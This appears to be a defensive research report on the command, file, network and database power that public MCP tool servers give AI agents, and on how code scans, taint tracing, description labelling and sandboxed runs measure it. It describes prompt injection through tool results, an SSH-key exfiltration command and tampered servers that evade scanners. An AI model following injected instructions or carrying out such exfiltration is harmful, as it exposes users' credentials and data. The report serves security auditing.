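# How much shell, file system and network power public tool servers give AI agents

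## What is a tool server, and what can it do on the machine it runs on?

A tool server is a program that offers an AI application functions to call, so that the model inside the application can act as well as write text. For example, a server might look up the weather or edit files on a laptop. Most public tool servers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published in November 2024. Developers download MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, according to the project's July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a security vendor's data on nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which 50.8% of developers had at least one MCP server installed.

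A tool server is ordinary software, often written by someone the installer has never met. Once it starts, it can do whatever its code attempts and the operating system permits. How much of this the AI agent can do through the server depends on the design of its tools.

### Host, server and tool

The host is the AI application that contains the model, for example Claude Desktop or a code editor with a built-in assistant. It connects to each server through a separate connector called a client. A tool is one function that a server offers. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation, and each server receives only the information it needs and cannot look into other servers. That separation covers only the conversation, so two servers that run on the same laptop under the same account can still read the same files unless someone has confined them.

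The weather example in the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* page shows a complete call:

1. The client sends the server a `tools/list` request. The server returns a definition of each tool: a name (`get_weather`), a description in plain English, and a machine-readable list of arguments. This tool has one required argument, `location`.
2. The host passes the definitions to the model along with the user's question, a step that Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP*, include in their account of the workflow. The model decides whether a tool would help. If so, it writes out the tool's name and the arguments, here `get_weather` with `location` set to New York.
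3. The client sends these to the server as a `tools/call` request, and the server runs the code behind the tool.
4. The server returns a result, in this case a few words of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy. The host hands the text to the model, which uses it to answer the user.

The documentation describes tools as "model-controlled" because the model picks the tool and fills in the arguments. The protocol doesn't send the server's code to the host. The host receives only the tool's name, description and arguments, plus any optional annotations about its behaviour, which the host must treat as untrusted unless they come from a server it trusts. A tool described as a weather lookup could also read a folder of documents before returning the forecast, and the four messages would look the same.

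### Local and remote servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two standard ways of carrying messages, described in its *Overview* (2026). In the first, stdio, the client starts the server as a process on the user's own machine and exchanges text with it directly. In the second, the client sends web requests to a server that usually runs elsewhere.

The official Model Context Protocol guide to local servers explains how to install the Filesystem Server, which lets Claude Desktop read, create, move and search files. In a configuration file, the user adds a command that downloads and runs the server, followed by the folders the server may use, such as Desktop and Downloads. The guide also warns that the server "runs with your user account permissions" and so "can perform any file operations you can perform manually". The server's own code has to enforce the folder list, because the operating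 system would let the same process open anything else that belongs to the user.

Android and iOS isolate apps from one another and check permissions while an app is running, whereas MCP servers, as Li and colleagues point out, typically run natively with few or no isolation boundaries. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* states that the stdio transport "is not a sandbox", a sandbox being a set of operating-system limits on what a running program can reach. Anyone who wants a local server to run with reduced privileges has to enforce that separately. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) advises hosts to launch servers with minimal access and let users grant more when a task needs it, but hosts can ignore this recommendation.

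A remote server runs its commands and opens its files on its operator's machine. The user exposes only the data in the tool's arguments and any outside account they connect. Anthropic notes that, for the connectors in its own products, a user's permissions mirror the access they already have on the outside service. That access can cover a whole mailbox, for example, but it does not include the user's disk. In Anthropic's *mcp quickstart*, local servers are the choice for tools that need a browser, the file system or a database connection on the user's machine. It is therefore mainly local servers that have power over the user's own computer.

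### The specification's warning

The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification includes the warning "Tools represent arbitrary code execution and must be treated with appropriate caution." In security, arbitrary code execution means the ability to make a computer run any instructions one likes, and it is normally among the worst results an attack can have. The first version of the specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), already contained the same wording.

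As a safeguard, the MCP specification requires hosts to obtain the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. It also states that MCP cannot enforce this at the protocol level, so a host that never asks can still exchange valid messages with a server. The more detailed page on tools has a weaker requirement, that a human "should" always be able to deny a call.

The warning is right about trust for every local server, since installing one means running a stranger's code. But it is much too general to show what an agent can do with a particular tool, because it applies equally to a weather lookup and an unrestricted command line.

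### Four powers

A tool server can be described in more detail by the kinds of effect it can have on the outside world, which this report calls powers and many papers call capabilities. Four of these powers matter most.

The power to run commands lets a tool server start other programs, often through a shell (the text interface in which a user types commands). A coding agent uses it to run a project's tests. File power lets the server read or write files, as when an agent reads source code and saves a summary next to it. Network power lets it send requests to other machines, for instance to fetch a web page. Database power lets it read or change the records in a database. The official documentation has a sample tool, `execute_sql`, which takes a query as text and runs it on Google's Spanner database. An analyst might use such a tool to count last month's orders.

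Researchers classify what servers can do in different ways. Li and colleagues read server code manually and sorted the resources into file, network, system and memory. Their "system" category covers starting processes and changing environment settings, while "memory" covers tasks such as performance monitoring and debugging. Databases have no category of their own.

The ability to run any command is the broadest of the four powers. Anyone who has it can usually also read files, send requests and query databases, because the machine already has programs that do these things. The official security guidance gives an example of a malicious startup command that, in a single line, reads the user's private SSH key (a credential for logging in to other computers) and sends it to an outside address with curl, a common program for web requests.

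### Two example servers

Two invented servers make the remaining distinctions concrete.

Server A has one tool, `save_note(title, text)`. When the agent calls it, the code writes the note to one fixed folder. It then runs one fixed command, `git add --all`, so that the version-control program git tracks the new file. Finally, it posts a notice with fixed wording to one fixed web address. Server B also has one tool, `run_command(command)`. It takes whatever text the agent supplies, runs it in a shell and returns the output.

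Servers A and B both contain code that starts another program. This is called code-level power, which means that the power appears somewhere in the source code, whether or not the agent can control it. An audit that searches source code for functions that start programs would find one in each server.

Tool-level power is power that the agent can direct through a tool's arguments. Only server B gives its agent this kind of power over commands. Server A's agent can make the git command run by saving a note, but it can't change which command runs by choosing a different title or text. It does have tool-level power over files, since it decides what goes into the note. That power has a scope, meaning a limit within which its use is meant to stay, which in this case is one folder. Other scopes might be a single web address or read-only database queries. B's command power is unscoped, so it is limited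 only by the permissions of the account that runs the server.

| Power | Server A: `save_note` | Server B: `run_command` |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | Code level only, one fixed git command | Tool level, unscoped |
| Files | Tool level, scoped to one folder | Anything the account can open, by way of commands |
| Network | Code level only, one fixed address | Anything the machine can reach, by way of commands |
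| Database | None | Any database the account can use, by way of commands |

Counting the powers in the source code would rank server A above server B, even though only B gives the agent free use of the machine. A's code runs a command, writes a file and sends a request, so it would score three. B's code needs little more than the line that starts the shell, so it would score one.

### Why a power is not a vulnerability

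A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone do what the design was supposed to prevent. Suppose A builds the file name from the note's title without checking it. A title that begins with `../`, the usual notation for the folder above, could then place a file outside the notes folder. A's code doesn't enforce its intended scope, and its developer can fix that.

B can write the same file in the same place without any flaw to patch, because its tool is meant to run any command. The Model Context Protocol documentation requires servers to validate all tool inputs, but for `run_command` any command the agent writes is a legitimate input. The project's security policy similarly treats injection bugs, authentication bypasses and sandbox escapes in the specification or the official kits as vulnerabilities, but lists intentional behaviours that do not qualify. On that view, a malicious local server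 gains nothing by attacking the application that launched it, since it "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run".

B can do harm even if its author is honest and its user knows what a shell is, because the model writes the commands, and models make mistakes. *Systematization of Knowledge* (2025), a survey of MCP security, describes a model that invents a value for a tool parameter and thereby sends sensitive data to a public log. A comparable mistake with B could delete a folder, while with A it would only leave a useless note there.

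Prompt injection is the other route, in which someone else chooses the harmful action. Tool results return to the model as text, which may come from a web page, an email or a bug report that a stranger wrote. If the text contains something phrased as an instruction, the model may follow it. In June 2026 the firm Tenet Security disclosed an attack on coding agents through services connected over MCP. Forkast reported that it succeeded 85% of the time across products including Claude Code and Cursor. An injected instruction can do no more than the agent's tools allow. With only server A, the agent can fill a folder with junk and trigger a lot of notices, but with server B it can carry out the SSH key theft described above, which requires a misjudgement by the model but no software malfunction.

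Human approval reduces the risk if the host asks for it and the user reads the command before clicking. The host handles approval, and the process varies with the application and its settings, but a scope that the server enforces applies whatever the user clicks. How much power a server adds also depends on what the agent could already do. Server B adds little to the many coding agents that come with their own shell, but a great deal to a chat application without one.

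### Where public servers come from

Users find tool servers in registries, which are public catalogues. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2025) compared six of them. MCP.so listed 15,704 servers, MCP Market 13,830, Glama 7,675, Smithery 5,625, PulseMCP 5,264 and Cursor Directory 1,560. The catalogues overlap, with 41.9% of projects appearing in more than one. After removing placeholders, inactive copies and entries without working code, Guo and colleagues kept only about half of the 17,630 entries they had collected.

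Anyone can publish in most registries. The official one, Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, stores descriptions that point to code held elsewhere, for example on the package site npm. Publishers must prove they control a GitHub account or a web domain, and under the Model Context Protocol publishing instructions, signing in with GitHub always grants a personal namespace to publish under. This shows which account a server came from, but not what the server does. The registry leaves security scanning to the package sites and other catalogues. Its maintainers remove malware, spam, illegal content and servers that do not work. Under Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy*, they leave up servers with known security vulnerabilities, and users "should assume minimal-to-no moderation".

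## How does an audit decide what a server can do?

An auditor has four kinds of evidence about a tool server. The source code shows which powerful functions the server contains, and deeper analysis of that code shows which of them the agent's arguments can reach. The tool descriptions show what the developer chose to tell the model. These three come from static analysis, which doesn't involve running the server. The fourth comes from dynamic analysis, in which the auditor runs the server and records what it does.

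These methods can give different answers about the same server. For example, if an audit finds that a third of servers can run commands, that might mean a third contain code that runs commands somewhere, or that a third let the agent choose the command.

### Matching function names in the code

The simplest method is to search the code for powerful functions, such as Python's `subprocess.run`, which starts another program, and `open(..., 'w')`, which opens a file for writing. The ecosystem-wide scans in the next section use this method because it can cover thousands of servers without installing any of them.

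As the previous section showed, such a search finds more powers in server A, which saves notes, than in server B, which gives the agent an open shell. The search can also match code that no tool calls. It misses functions that the code calls indirectly and any code in a language the rules don't cover.

An audit's error rate depends heavily on what it looks for. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, ran 31 patterns over public server code and checked 42 flags by hand in each of seven classes. For software packages without a fixed version number, 39 of the 42 flags were right. For command injection, where outside text reaches a shell unsafely, only 7 were right. Kraishan was the only rater and counted undecidable cases as false alarms, so the true share of correct flags may be somewhat higher.

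By contrast, PyPI's *reachscan* page, which documents a scanner for agent code, gives a false-alarm rate of 1.9% for shell functions. Both results are plausible, because it's easy to tell that a function is present but much harder to tell by matching text where its input comes from.

### Tracing an argument to a sensitive function

Taint analysis addresses the harder question. Sun, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *VIPER-MCP*, describe a version for tool servers:

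1. The analysis marks every tool argument as a source, since the agent supplies it.
2. It marks sensitive functions as sinks, including those that start programs, open files or send web requests.
3. It builds a graph of how values move between variables and functions.
4. It reports each path from a source to a sink, unless the path passes through a check that makes the value safe.
5. It matches each reported path to the tool that contains it.

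In server A, the note's title and text reach the function that writes the file, but no argument reaches the git command or the web address. In server B, the `command` argument goes directly to the shell. Of the four methods, tracing arguments this way comes closest to measuring how much power each tool gives an agent.

Tracing fails when the analysis cannot match code to tools. *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) reports that many servers send all calls through one generic handler, which looks up the right function by name. A tracer has to reconstruct that lookup first. A tracer also finds only the sinks on its list. VIPER-MCP missed 10 of 130 servers with known flaws because those flaws were of types it doesn't model, such as SQL injection (inserting commands into a database query).

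A bigger problem is that most tracers are designed to find flaws, not to list what a server can do. Sun and colleagues exclude tools whose stated purpose is to run arbitrary commands, so their tracer, VIPER-MCP, would not flag server B. It also would not flag server A if the server checked file names properly, even though the agent could still write notes. An audit of powers would have to report both servers and record the file name check as a limit on where the agent can write.

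### Labelling the tool descriptions

A person or a language model can also read each tool's name, description and arguments and decide which powers the tool has. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) gave a model all of a server's tools at once and asked it to pick out those that fetch outside text, read private data or send data out. Seeing all the tools together gives the model context when one tool's description is vague.

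Server B is easy to label from `run_command(command)` alone. For server A, a reader would correctly infer that the agent can write a file, but would learn about the git command and the web notice only if the developer had mentioned them. A description such as "saves a note" also doesn't show whether the code confines notes to one folder. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) labels powers and risky arguments this way, so it treats its output as an estimate of what the description suggests and makes no claim about the code.

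Dishonest servers are the hardest to audit by reading tool descriptions. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prepared 82 malicious alterations to real MCP servers for *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*. Fifty-two changed what the server did, for instance by making it read a credential file during an ordinary call, but left the tool list identical to the original, so reading the descriptions could not have revealed them.

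### Running the server

A program must make a system call, a request to the core of the operating system (the kernel), to open a file, start another program or connect to another machine. An auditor can therefore run a server in a sandbox, call its tools and record the system calls. *Preflight* (2026) does this in a restricted container, where it also logs network traffic and compares the files before and after the run.

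A recording of `save_note` on server A would show git starting, a file changing and a connection going out. One call can't show that the git command is fixed. For that, the tester would have to vary the title and text and see that the command stays the same. With server B, the recording depends on the tester's choice of command. If the tester only asks it to print "hello", the log shows a shell and little else. A run can thus prove that a power exists but can't prove that one is absent. (*My Credentials, Please* (2026) uses three runs per tool to test file limits, which a later section covers.)

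Many servers fail before an audit can observe what they do. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) records servers that failed to build, start or complete a call, and notes that many tools need particular arguments, credentials or files before they do anything of interest.

Recordings can also contain too much, because any program reads libraries and settings as it starts. Preflight strips out installer activity, temporary paths and similar noise before it compares two versions of a server.

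| Evidence | Server A (`save_note`) | Server B (`run_command`) | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function names | Commands, files, network | Commands | Ignores whether the agent has any control |
| Argument tracing | Files | Commands | Loses the path from tool to function; flaw-finders skip intended powers |
| Descriptions | Files | Commands | Misses whatever the developer left out |
| Test run | Commands, files, network | Whatever the tester tried | Misses untested actions; picks up start-up activity |

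### Inside mcp-sec-audit

In March, Huang, Huang and Milani Fard (2026) presented an auditor called mcp-sec-audit in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities*. It combines several of these methods and is meant for use before anyone deploys a server.

1. **Rulebook.** A text file defines families of powers, such as `command_exec` and `file_write`. Each family has keywords or search patterns that indicate it and a weight for its severity.
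2. **Static pass.** The auditor searches Python code and tool descriptions for those patterns and gives each match a confidence value.
3. **Sandboxed run.** If the user asks for it, the auditor starts the server in a Docker container. A program called a fuzzer then connects as an MCP client and calls the tools with hostile arguments, such as shell commands and file paths that climb out of the intended folder.
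4. **Kernel monitoring.** Meanwhile, a monitor attached to the container records system calls, file activity and network connections. It uses eBPF, a Linux feature for running small observation programs inside the kernel. The auditor then converts this log into evidence for each family.
5. **Score and advice.** The auditor adds up the findings, assigns a level from low to critical, and recommends precautions such as read-only access to folders.

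The score is a weighted sum of the confidence values:

score = Σ (weight of the family × confidence that the server has it)

The static pass could not rank server B above server A at equal confidence, whatever positive weights it used, because A's code contains the only family found in B's code plus two others. The sandboxed run should do better, because B would execute the fuzzer's hostile commands, while A would at most write them in a note.

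### What the tests of mcp-sec-audit found

In the first of three tests, Huang and colleagues used a single Python file they wrote to run commands, use files and access the network. The static pass found all three powers in under two seconds and scored the file 42.5 out of 100, a medium risk.

The second used 491 samples from MCPTox, a benchmark of attacks hidden in tool descriptions that covers 45 real servers. mcp-sec-audit flagged 367 of them, or 74.7%. Huang and colleagues report a "100% detection rate", but that figure leaves out the other 124 samples, which contained no explicit indicators of a power. It therefore shows little more than that a pattern matcher finds its patterns where they occur. Someone deciding whether to trust the auditor with an unfamiliar server needs the 74.7% figure, because they can't know in advance whether a description contains the right words.

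The flagged samples produced 663 matches. By our arithmetic, 283 of these (43%) belong to three families that describe attacks, such as prompt injection, rather than powers. The remaining 380 include 179 for writing files and 46 for running commands. All the matches come from words in descriptions, so they don't establish what any of the 45 servers' code can do.

For the third test, Huang and colleagues ran both the static and the dynamic analysis on a public collection of nine deliberately vulnerable servers.

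| Server's theme | Language | Static score | Dynamic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| File system workspace | Python | 29.0 | 48.5 |
| Wikipedia access | Python | 15.0 | 34.2 |
| Malicious code execution | JavaScript | 0 | 65.3 |
| Secrets and personal data | JavaScript | 0 | 62.3 |
| Indirect prompt injection (two servers) | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 each |
| Malicious tools | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 |
| Look-alike package name | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 |
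| Outdated packages | JavaScript | 0 | 60.7 |

Static analysis caught both Python servers and none of the seven in JavaScript. The rulebook has patterns for JavaScript, but the static analyser can't yet process the language. Dynamic analysis flagged all nine, since a system call looks much the same whatever language the program uses. (The paper gives the average rise from static to dynamic score as 36.2 points, but its own table works out at 52.2.)

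The five identical scores of 60.7 are odd, because a look-alike package name and an outdated dependency are very different problems from a tool that carries hidden instructions. The scores could still be right if the five servers have the same powers, since an audit of powers should ignore flaws. The servers might also share code, as they come from one collection.

The monitor may instead be recording ordinary start-up activity. Huang and colleagues don't test this explanation, but it seems at least as likely to us. A JavaScript server typically loads many files and may start other processes or open connections before anyone calls a tool. That would produce a common baseline of about 60 points, with a few more for the two servers that did something unusual. It would also fit the lower scores of the two Python servers, which start differently.

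King and colleagues encountered a similar problem when they applied standard rules from Falco, a program that watches system calls for suspicious behaviour, to recordings of AI agents at work. Every session, malicious or benign, triggered at least one rule. The rule for starting a shell fired in 99.3% of benign sessions and 99.2% of malicious ones, because the agent program itself starts shells all the time. Those recordings cover whole agent sessions, so they show that the problem is real but not that it explains the 60.7. Testing a harmless JavaScript server with no powers would help settle whether it does, but Huang and colleagues report no such test and no false-alarm rate.

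The thresholds also look too lenient. Huang and colleagues suggest that a development team could block any new code that scores "critical". No server in their tests scored that high, not even the one that executes malicious code, so this rule would have blocked none of them.

### How reachscan sorts powers

reachscan, by a developer who writes as vinmay, examines code without running it and has seven categories. They overlap only partly with those that mcp-sec-audit reported in its MCPTox test.

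| Effect | mcp-sec-audit | reachscan |
|---|---|---|
| Start other programs | `command_exec` | EXECUTE |
| Run code supplied as text | No separate family | DYNAMIC |
| Read files | `file_read` | READ |
| Write files | `file_write` | WRITE |
| Send data over the network | `network_outbound` | SEND |
| Accept connections | `network_inbound` | None |
| Read credentials or environment settings | `env_access` | SECRETS |
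| Work in the background | None | AUTONOMY |
| Use a database | None | None |
| Attack wording in descriptions | Three families | None |

Neither auditor has a category for databases, so a tool that can delete every customer record might appear only as network traffic, or not at all. The omission is a choice, since the scanner described on AppSec Santa's *mcp-audit* page labels database access, along with file reading, outgoing network traffic, shell commands and secrets.

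reachscan also tries to establish whether the agent can trigger a power. It finds the functions that a server registers as tools and follows the calls from each one for up to eight steps. Each finding then gets one of five labels: reachable, unreachable, run when the code loads, unknown, or no entry points found.

This is more informative than a plain search but less so than argument tracing. A power counts as "reachable" if the agent can trigger it, even if the agent can't control what it does. Server A's git command would count because `save_note` calls it, although the agent can't alter the command.

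A category also doesn't show how tightly the code restricts a power. The main example in vinmay's *I scanned 50 MCP servers to see what they can actually do* is blender-mcp, a server for the 3D program Blender. One of its tools takes Python code from the agent and runs it with Python's `exec` function. The server passes `exec` a list of permitted names that contains only Blender's own library, but Python adds its standard built-in functions unless the programmer removes them, and vinmay confirmed that code run this way can read files and start other programs.

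Two other servers in the same scan handle the risk properly. One from AWS removes the dangerous built-ins before it calls `exec`, and one for the StarRocks database evaluates text only if it is a specific type of chart command. All three fall under DYNAMIC. Counting only EXECUTE could also miss a server that can reach a shell only through `exec`.

reachscan's developer reports an overall false-alarm rate of 0.47%, based on a check of ten large open-source projects. The PyPI page gives the sample as about 3,900 findings, but vinmay's *I built "npm audit" for AI agents* gives 1,912 for the same rate. Most of the ten projects are agent frameworks such as LangChain, not tool servers.

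The rate also leaves out everything reachscan misses. Of the 50 server projects that vinmay scanned, about a third could run shell commands, but 22 produced no findings. Many of those 22 are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and reachscan can find the tools there but does not analyse what they do. An empty report from either auditor may just mean that the server is written in a language the auditor does not analyse.

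### What a risk score measures

Auditors often reduce their findings to one number, but their formulas differ too much for the numbers to be comparable. Kraishan gives a server 5 points for each high-severity class of problem, 3 for medium and 1 for low, however many times the problem occurs. A flag for command injection adds 5 points, although only 7 of the 42 such flags Kraishan checked were correct.

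In *MCP-in-SoS*, Kumar, Srikanteswara and colleagues (2026) use a much more elaborate score for 222 Python servers. They multiply likelihood by impact for each type of weakness, using public catalogues of software weaknesses and attacks. They then combine these values for each server, adjust for the number of findings, take a logarithm and rescale the result so that the lowest server in the sample gets 0 and the highest gets 100. They divide this scale into 20-point bands, from "very low" to "very high". Of the 191 servers with at least one weakness, 47.6% scored high and 18.3% very high.

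Because of the rescaling, a band such as "high" describes a server relative to the others in the sample. If three servers have raw scores of 10, 100 and 1,000, the middle one gets 50 on the logarithmic scale, which is "medium". If a fourth server with a raw score of 10,000 joins the sample, the server with a raw score of 100 drops to 33, which is "low", even though its code hasn't changed.

The catalogue values are also only typical. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a type of weakness closely related to prompt injection scores 5 out of 100, though its real effect depends on what the server can reach. A plain list of a server's powers and their limits would be more useful than any of these scores to someone deciding whether to install it.

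### How far scanners agree

The number of servers an audit flags can depend heavily on which scanner it uses. Cankurt (2026), in *MCP Server Security Audit 2026*, ran two scanners on the same 33 local servers, which had 433 tools. Cisco's mcp-scanner, which matches patterns in tool descriptions, raised 27 flags on 10 servers. The other, mcp-scan, flagged all 33 servers. It produced 37 findings, but 33 of them (one per server) were changes in a tool's definition between two requests, which Cankurt judged harmless. The two scanners look for different things, as Cankurt emphasises, so the comparison doesn't show which is more accurate.

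Sun and colleagues ran a stricter test on 130 servers known to have flaws and 130 that two experts had judged free of them. The Cisco scanner, which used a language model to help it judge in this test, flagged 35 of the flawed servers and 32 of the sound ones. MCPSafetyScanner, which uses AI agents to probe a running server, flagged 47 flawed servers and 56 sound ones. VIPER-MCP flagged 120 flawed servers and no sound ones, but it had an advantage because it had itself discovered 67 of the 130 flawed servers.

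King and colleagues got a similarly weak result for the Cisco scanner using only its patterns. It caught 15.9% of the sessions in which a tampered server carried out its attack and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the others, no better than guessing. In *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), mcp-scan detected 4 of 120 servers built to be malicious.

The largest comparisons of scanners cover agent skills, which are packages of instructions and code for an agent, rather than MCP servers. In *After the Party* (2026), three scanners each checked the same 61,990 skills. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of them, but all three flagged only 446. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) found that, for any pair of scanners, the skills flagged by both made up at most 10.4% of those flagged by either. Agreement between pairs was at most 0.082 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

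Some of this disagreement comes from confusing powers with threats. Sun and colleagues say many of MCPSafetyScanner's false alarms occur because it treats ordinary file or process access as a sign of compromise. Cankurt considered only 6 of the Cisco scanner's 27 flags genuine concerns, and the audit elsewhere lists one of those six as a false alarm. Ten of the rejected flags were for things the tools are designed to do, nine of them on a server that controls a web browser. An audit of powers would keep most of those ten, because that server lets an agent run JavaScript and open any web page.

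## How many servers contain code that runs commands, opens files or uses the network?

Scans of public source code have found sensitive functions in between half and four fifths of tool servers. Estimates for individual powers vary much more, from 17.5% to 48.3% of servers for code that starts other programs and from 23.9% to 82% for code that handles files. Most of this spread is probably because the researchers looked for different functions, not because the servers differed.

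All of these figures are for code-level power, so they include functions that the agent can't control.

### The large scans of 2025

Li and colleagues scanned 2,562 servers from the catalogue MCP Market and published their results in July 2025. Their crawler downloaded each server's source code from the repository linked in its listing. They then removed folders of third-party code, such as `node_modules` in JavaScript projects, so that a function inside a library wouldn't be counted as the server's own. Parsers for Python, JavaScript and Java extracted the function calls from the remaining files, and the researchers compared these calls with a list of sensitive functions. When a syntax error stopped a parser, they used a plain text search instead.

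Guo and colleagues applied a similar list to the 8,060 servers left after they cleaned up the six catalogues. Their list has five groups of functions: network requests, system commands, file operations, code execution (running text as code, for example with `eval`) and changes to a web page's HTML.

In another large scan, Plate and Compagna (2025) analysed 10,663 GitHub repositories for Endor Labs, a software security company, and reported in *State of Dependency Management 2025* that 82% of MCP servers use sensitive functions. Kennedy (2026) breaks the results down for 2,614 servers in *Classic Vulnerabilities Meet AI Infrastructure*, an article on the company's blog. Neither the report's summary nor Kennedy's article explains why the breakdown covers only about a quarter of the repositories.

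| What the code does | Li and colleagues (2,562 servers) | Guo and colleagues (8,060 servers) | Kennedy (2,614 servers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts other programs | 48.3% (1,237), including other system functions | 17.5% (about 1,410) | 34% |
| Runs text as code | – | 18.4% (1,482) | 67% |
| Handles files | 23.9% (613) | – | 82% |
| Uses the network | 56.1% (1,438) | At least 33.5% (over 2,700) | – |
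| Any function on the list | – | 50.8% (4,095) | – |

We calculated the percentages in the first two columns from the papers' counts of servers. A dash means the text has no separate figure. Li and colleagues also found 25 servers (1.0%) with functions that manage memory directly. Their four counts add up to 3,313, so many servers must fall into more than one category.

In the introduction to their paper, Guo and colleagues put the share of servers with code that may call sensitive functions at only 11.2%, which would be about 900 servers instead of 4,095. They add that authentication services make up 43% of these. Neither percentage appears in the section on the scan, and the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The introduction also differs from later sections on other results. For example, the 41.9% overlap between catalogues mentioned earlier comes from the introduction, but the section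 on catalogues gives 32.3%. The introduction may therefore contain figures from an earlier stage of the work. The 50.8% is more reliable because the paper describes the scan behind it.

### Code that starts other programs

Li and colleagues' 48.3% is too high as an estimate of command execution, because their "system" category also includes reading environment settings, which doesn't let a server run anything. These settings are named values that a program receives when it starts, and developers often use them to give a server its access keys. One of the paper's case studies, a web research server, loads its settings with `load_dotenv()`.

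It's hard to say how large the overcount is because Li and colleagues don't print the full list of functions in the category. Their examples, including `os.system` and `subprocess.call`, all start programs.

Guo and colleagues' command group is narrower. Their examples are `os.system`, `subprocess.run` and `subprocess.Popen` in Python, and `child_process.exec` and `child_process.spawn` in JavaScript. These all start other programs, so 17.5% is the closest measure of code that runs commands. It could be somewhat low, since the printed examples leave out `subprocess.call`. Kennedy's 34% covers functions "related to Command Injection", but the article doesn't name them. The small scan by vinmay also came to about a third. Li and colleagues' share is higher still, but their category is broader. We think the true share of public servers with code that runs commands is probably between a sixth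 and a third.

A server that runs text as code can often reach a shell too, like the Blender server in the previous section. Guo and colleagues found 1,482 servers with functions that run text as code, but they don't report how many of these also start programs directly. Between 18.4% and 35.9% of servers can do at least one of the two, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

Kennedy's figure of 67% for "Code Injection" functions looks much too high to be the share of servers that use `eval` or something similar. It would mean that servers that run text as code are twice as common as servers that start another program. Endor Labs may have used a broad list that includes more ordinary functions, but there is no way to check without the list.

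### Network and file functions

Li and colleagues found network functions in 56.1% of servers, compared with about a third in Guo and colleagues' scan. The difference in samples probably doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues took their sample from MCP Market, where Guo and colleagues judged only 26.4% of server entries to be valid projects. Li and colleagues also removed invalid repositories, but any placeholders they missed would contain little code and so would lower their percentages.

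Network functions are also the least surprising kind to find in a tool server, because even fetching a weather forecast requires a web request. Another of Li and colleagues' case studies, twitter-mcp, posts and searches tweets, so it needs network access, and it uses the function `post`. They warn that a malicious operator could alter a tweet before the server publishes it, but that risk has little to do with how much network power the agent has. A match on `post` doesn't show whether the server contacts one fixed service or lets the agent send data to any address.

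The estimates for files, 23.9% and 82%, are too far apart to combine. Kennedy's 82% covers "file system operations prone to Path Traversal", the `../` flaw described earlier. A scan that counts every file operation will include servers that only read their own settings file, which could make the share very high. Li and colleagues describe their target as high-risk calls, and their program checked a function's arguments as well as its name. It may therefore have left out many routine uses of `open()`, but the paper doesn't give its rule for which calls count as high-risk.

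The number of servers that let the agent open files is a separate question. A later section covers newer evidence from *My Credentials, Please* on file limits.

### Which kinds of server have which functions

Li and colleagues sorted their results by MCP Market's categories. They label the numbers as API calls, meaning calls to sensitive functions, but the numbers appear to be counts of servers. In their table by GitHub stars (discussed in a later section), the totals add up to exactly 2,562. The category totals add up to 2,617, perhaps because some servers belong to two categories. The table below treats the numbers as server counts and shows the share of servers with each kind of function in the eight largest categories, excluding "Other".

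| Category | Servers | Network | System | Files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 626 | 51.9% | 53.7% | 24.9% |
| API development | 511 | 61.3% | 38.2% | 15.1% |
| Data science and machine learning | 196 | 66.8% | 51.0% | 27.6% |
| Productivity and workflow | 147 | 55.8% | 69.4% | 35.4% |
| Web scraping and data collection | 82 | 78.0% | 41.5% | 13.4% |
| Security and testing | 77 | 44.2% | 80.5% | 31.2% |
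| Collaboration tools | 72 | 88.9% | 40.3% | 16.7% |
| Deployment and operations | 67 | 44.8% | 71.6% | 31.3% |

Developer tools and API development have the highest totals because they contain the most servers. Li and colleagues conclude from these totals that the two categories carry the highest risk, but API development is below average for system functions (38.2% against 48.3%) and for files (15.1% against 23.9%).

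System functions are most common in security and testing servers, possibly because these servers start other programs to run their scans. More than two thirds of productivity servers also have system functions, which is more surprising because someone who installs a tool to organise their work may not expect it to start programs. Some of these matches could be harmless reads of environment settings.

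The sample also includes 42 database management servers. The results have no category for databases, so these servers are counted only for the other things their code does.

### Why JavaScript servers match more often than Python servers

Guo and colleagues' scan found network functions about three times as often in JavaScript servers as in Python servers. It found them in 2,160 of 4,433 JavaScript servers (48.7%) and 512 of 3,087 Python servers (16.6%). It found functions that run text as code in 1,260 JavaScript servers (28.4%) and 217 Python servers (7.0%). We calculated the percentages from the paper's counts.

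The list of functions could explain much of the network gap. For Python, the paper's examples are `requests.get`, `urllib.request.urlopen` and `socket.connect`. They don't include `requests.post`, which sends data, or anything from `httpx`, another popular library for web requests. If the full list has the same omissions, the scan missed many Python servers that use the network. If Python servers had matched at the same rate as JavaScript servers, the total would have been about 3,700 servers, or 46% of the sample, much closer to Li and colleagues' 56.1%.

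But the paper describes its examples as representative, and they include no JavaScript network functions. The researchers must have searched for some, since they found 2,160 matches. The printed list is therefore incomplete, so it makes an undercount in Python plausible but can't confirm it.

The list is less helpful for explaining the gap in running text as code. The examples are `eval` and `exec` for Python and `eval` and `Function()` for JavaScript. These are roughly equivalent, yet the JavaScript rate is four times as high. JavaScript developers often publish a bundle, a single file that combines their own code with the libraries it uses, and some libraries call `Function()` internally. Li and colleagues removed library folders before they searched. Guo and colleagues don't mention doing so, and bundles can sit outside those folders anyway. We suspect that bundled library code accounts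 for a good part of the gap, but checking a few dozen of the 1,260 matches by hand would be a much better test.

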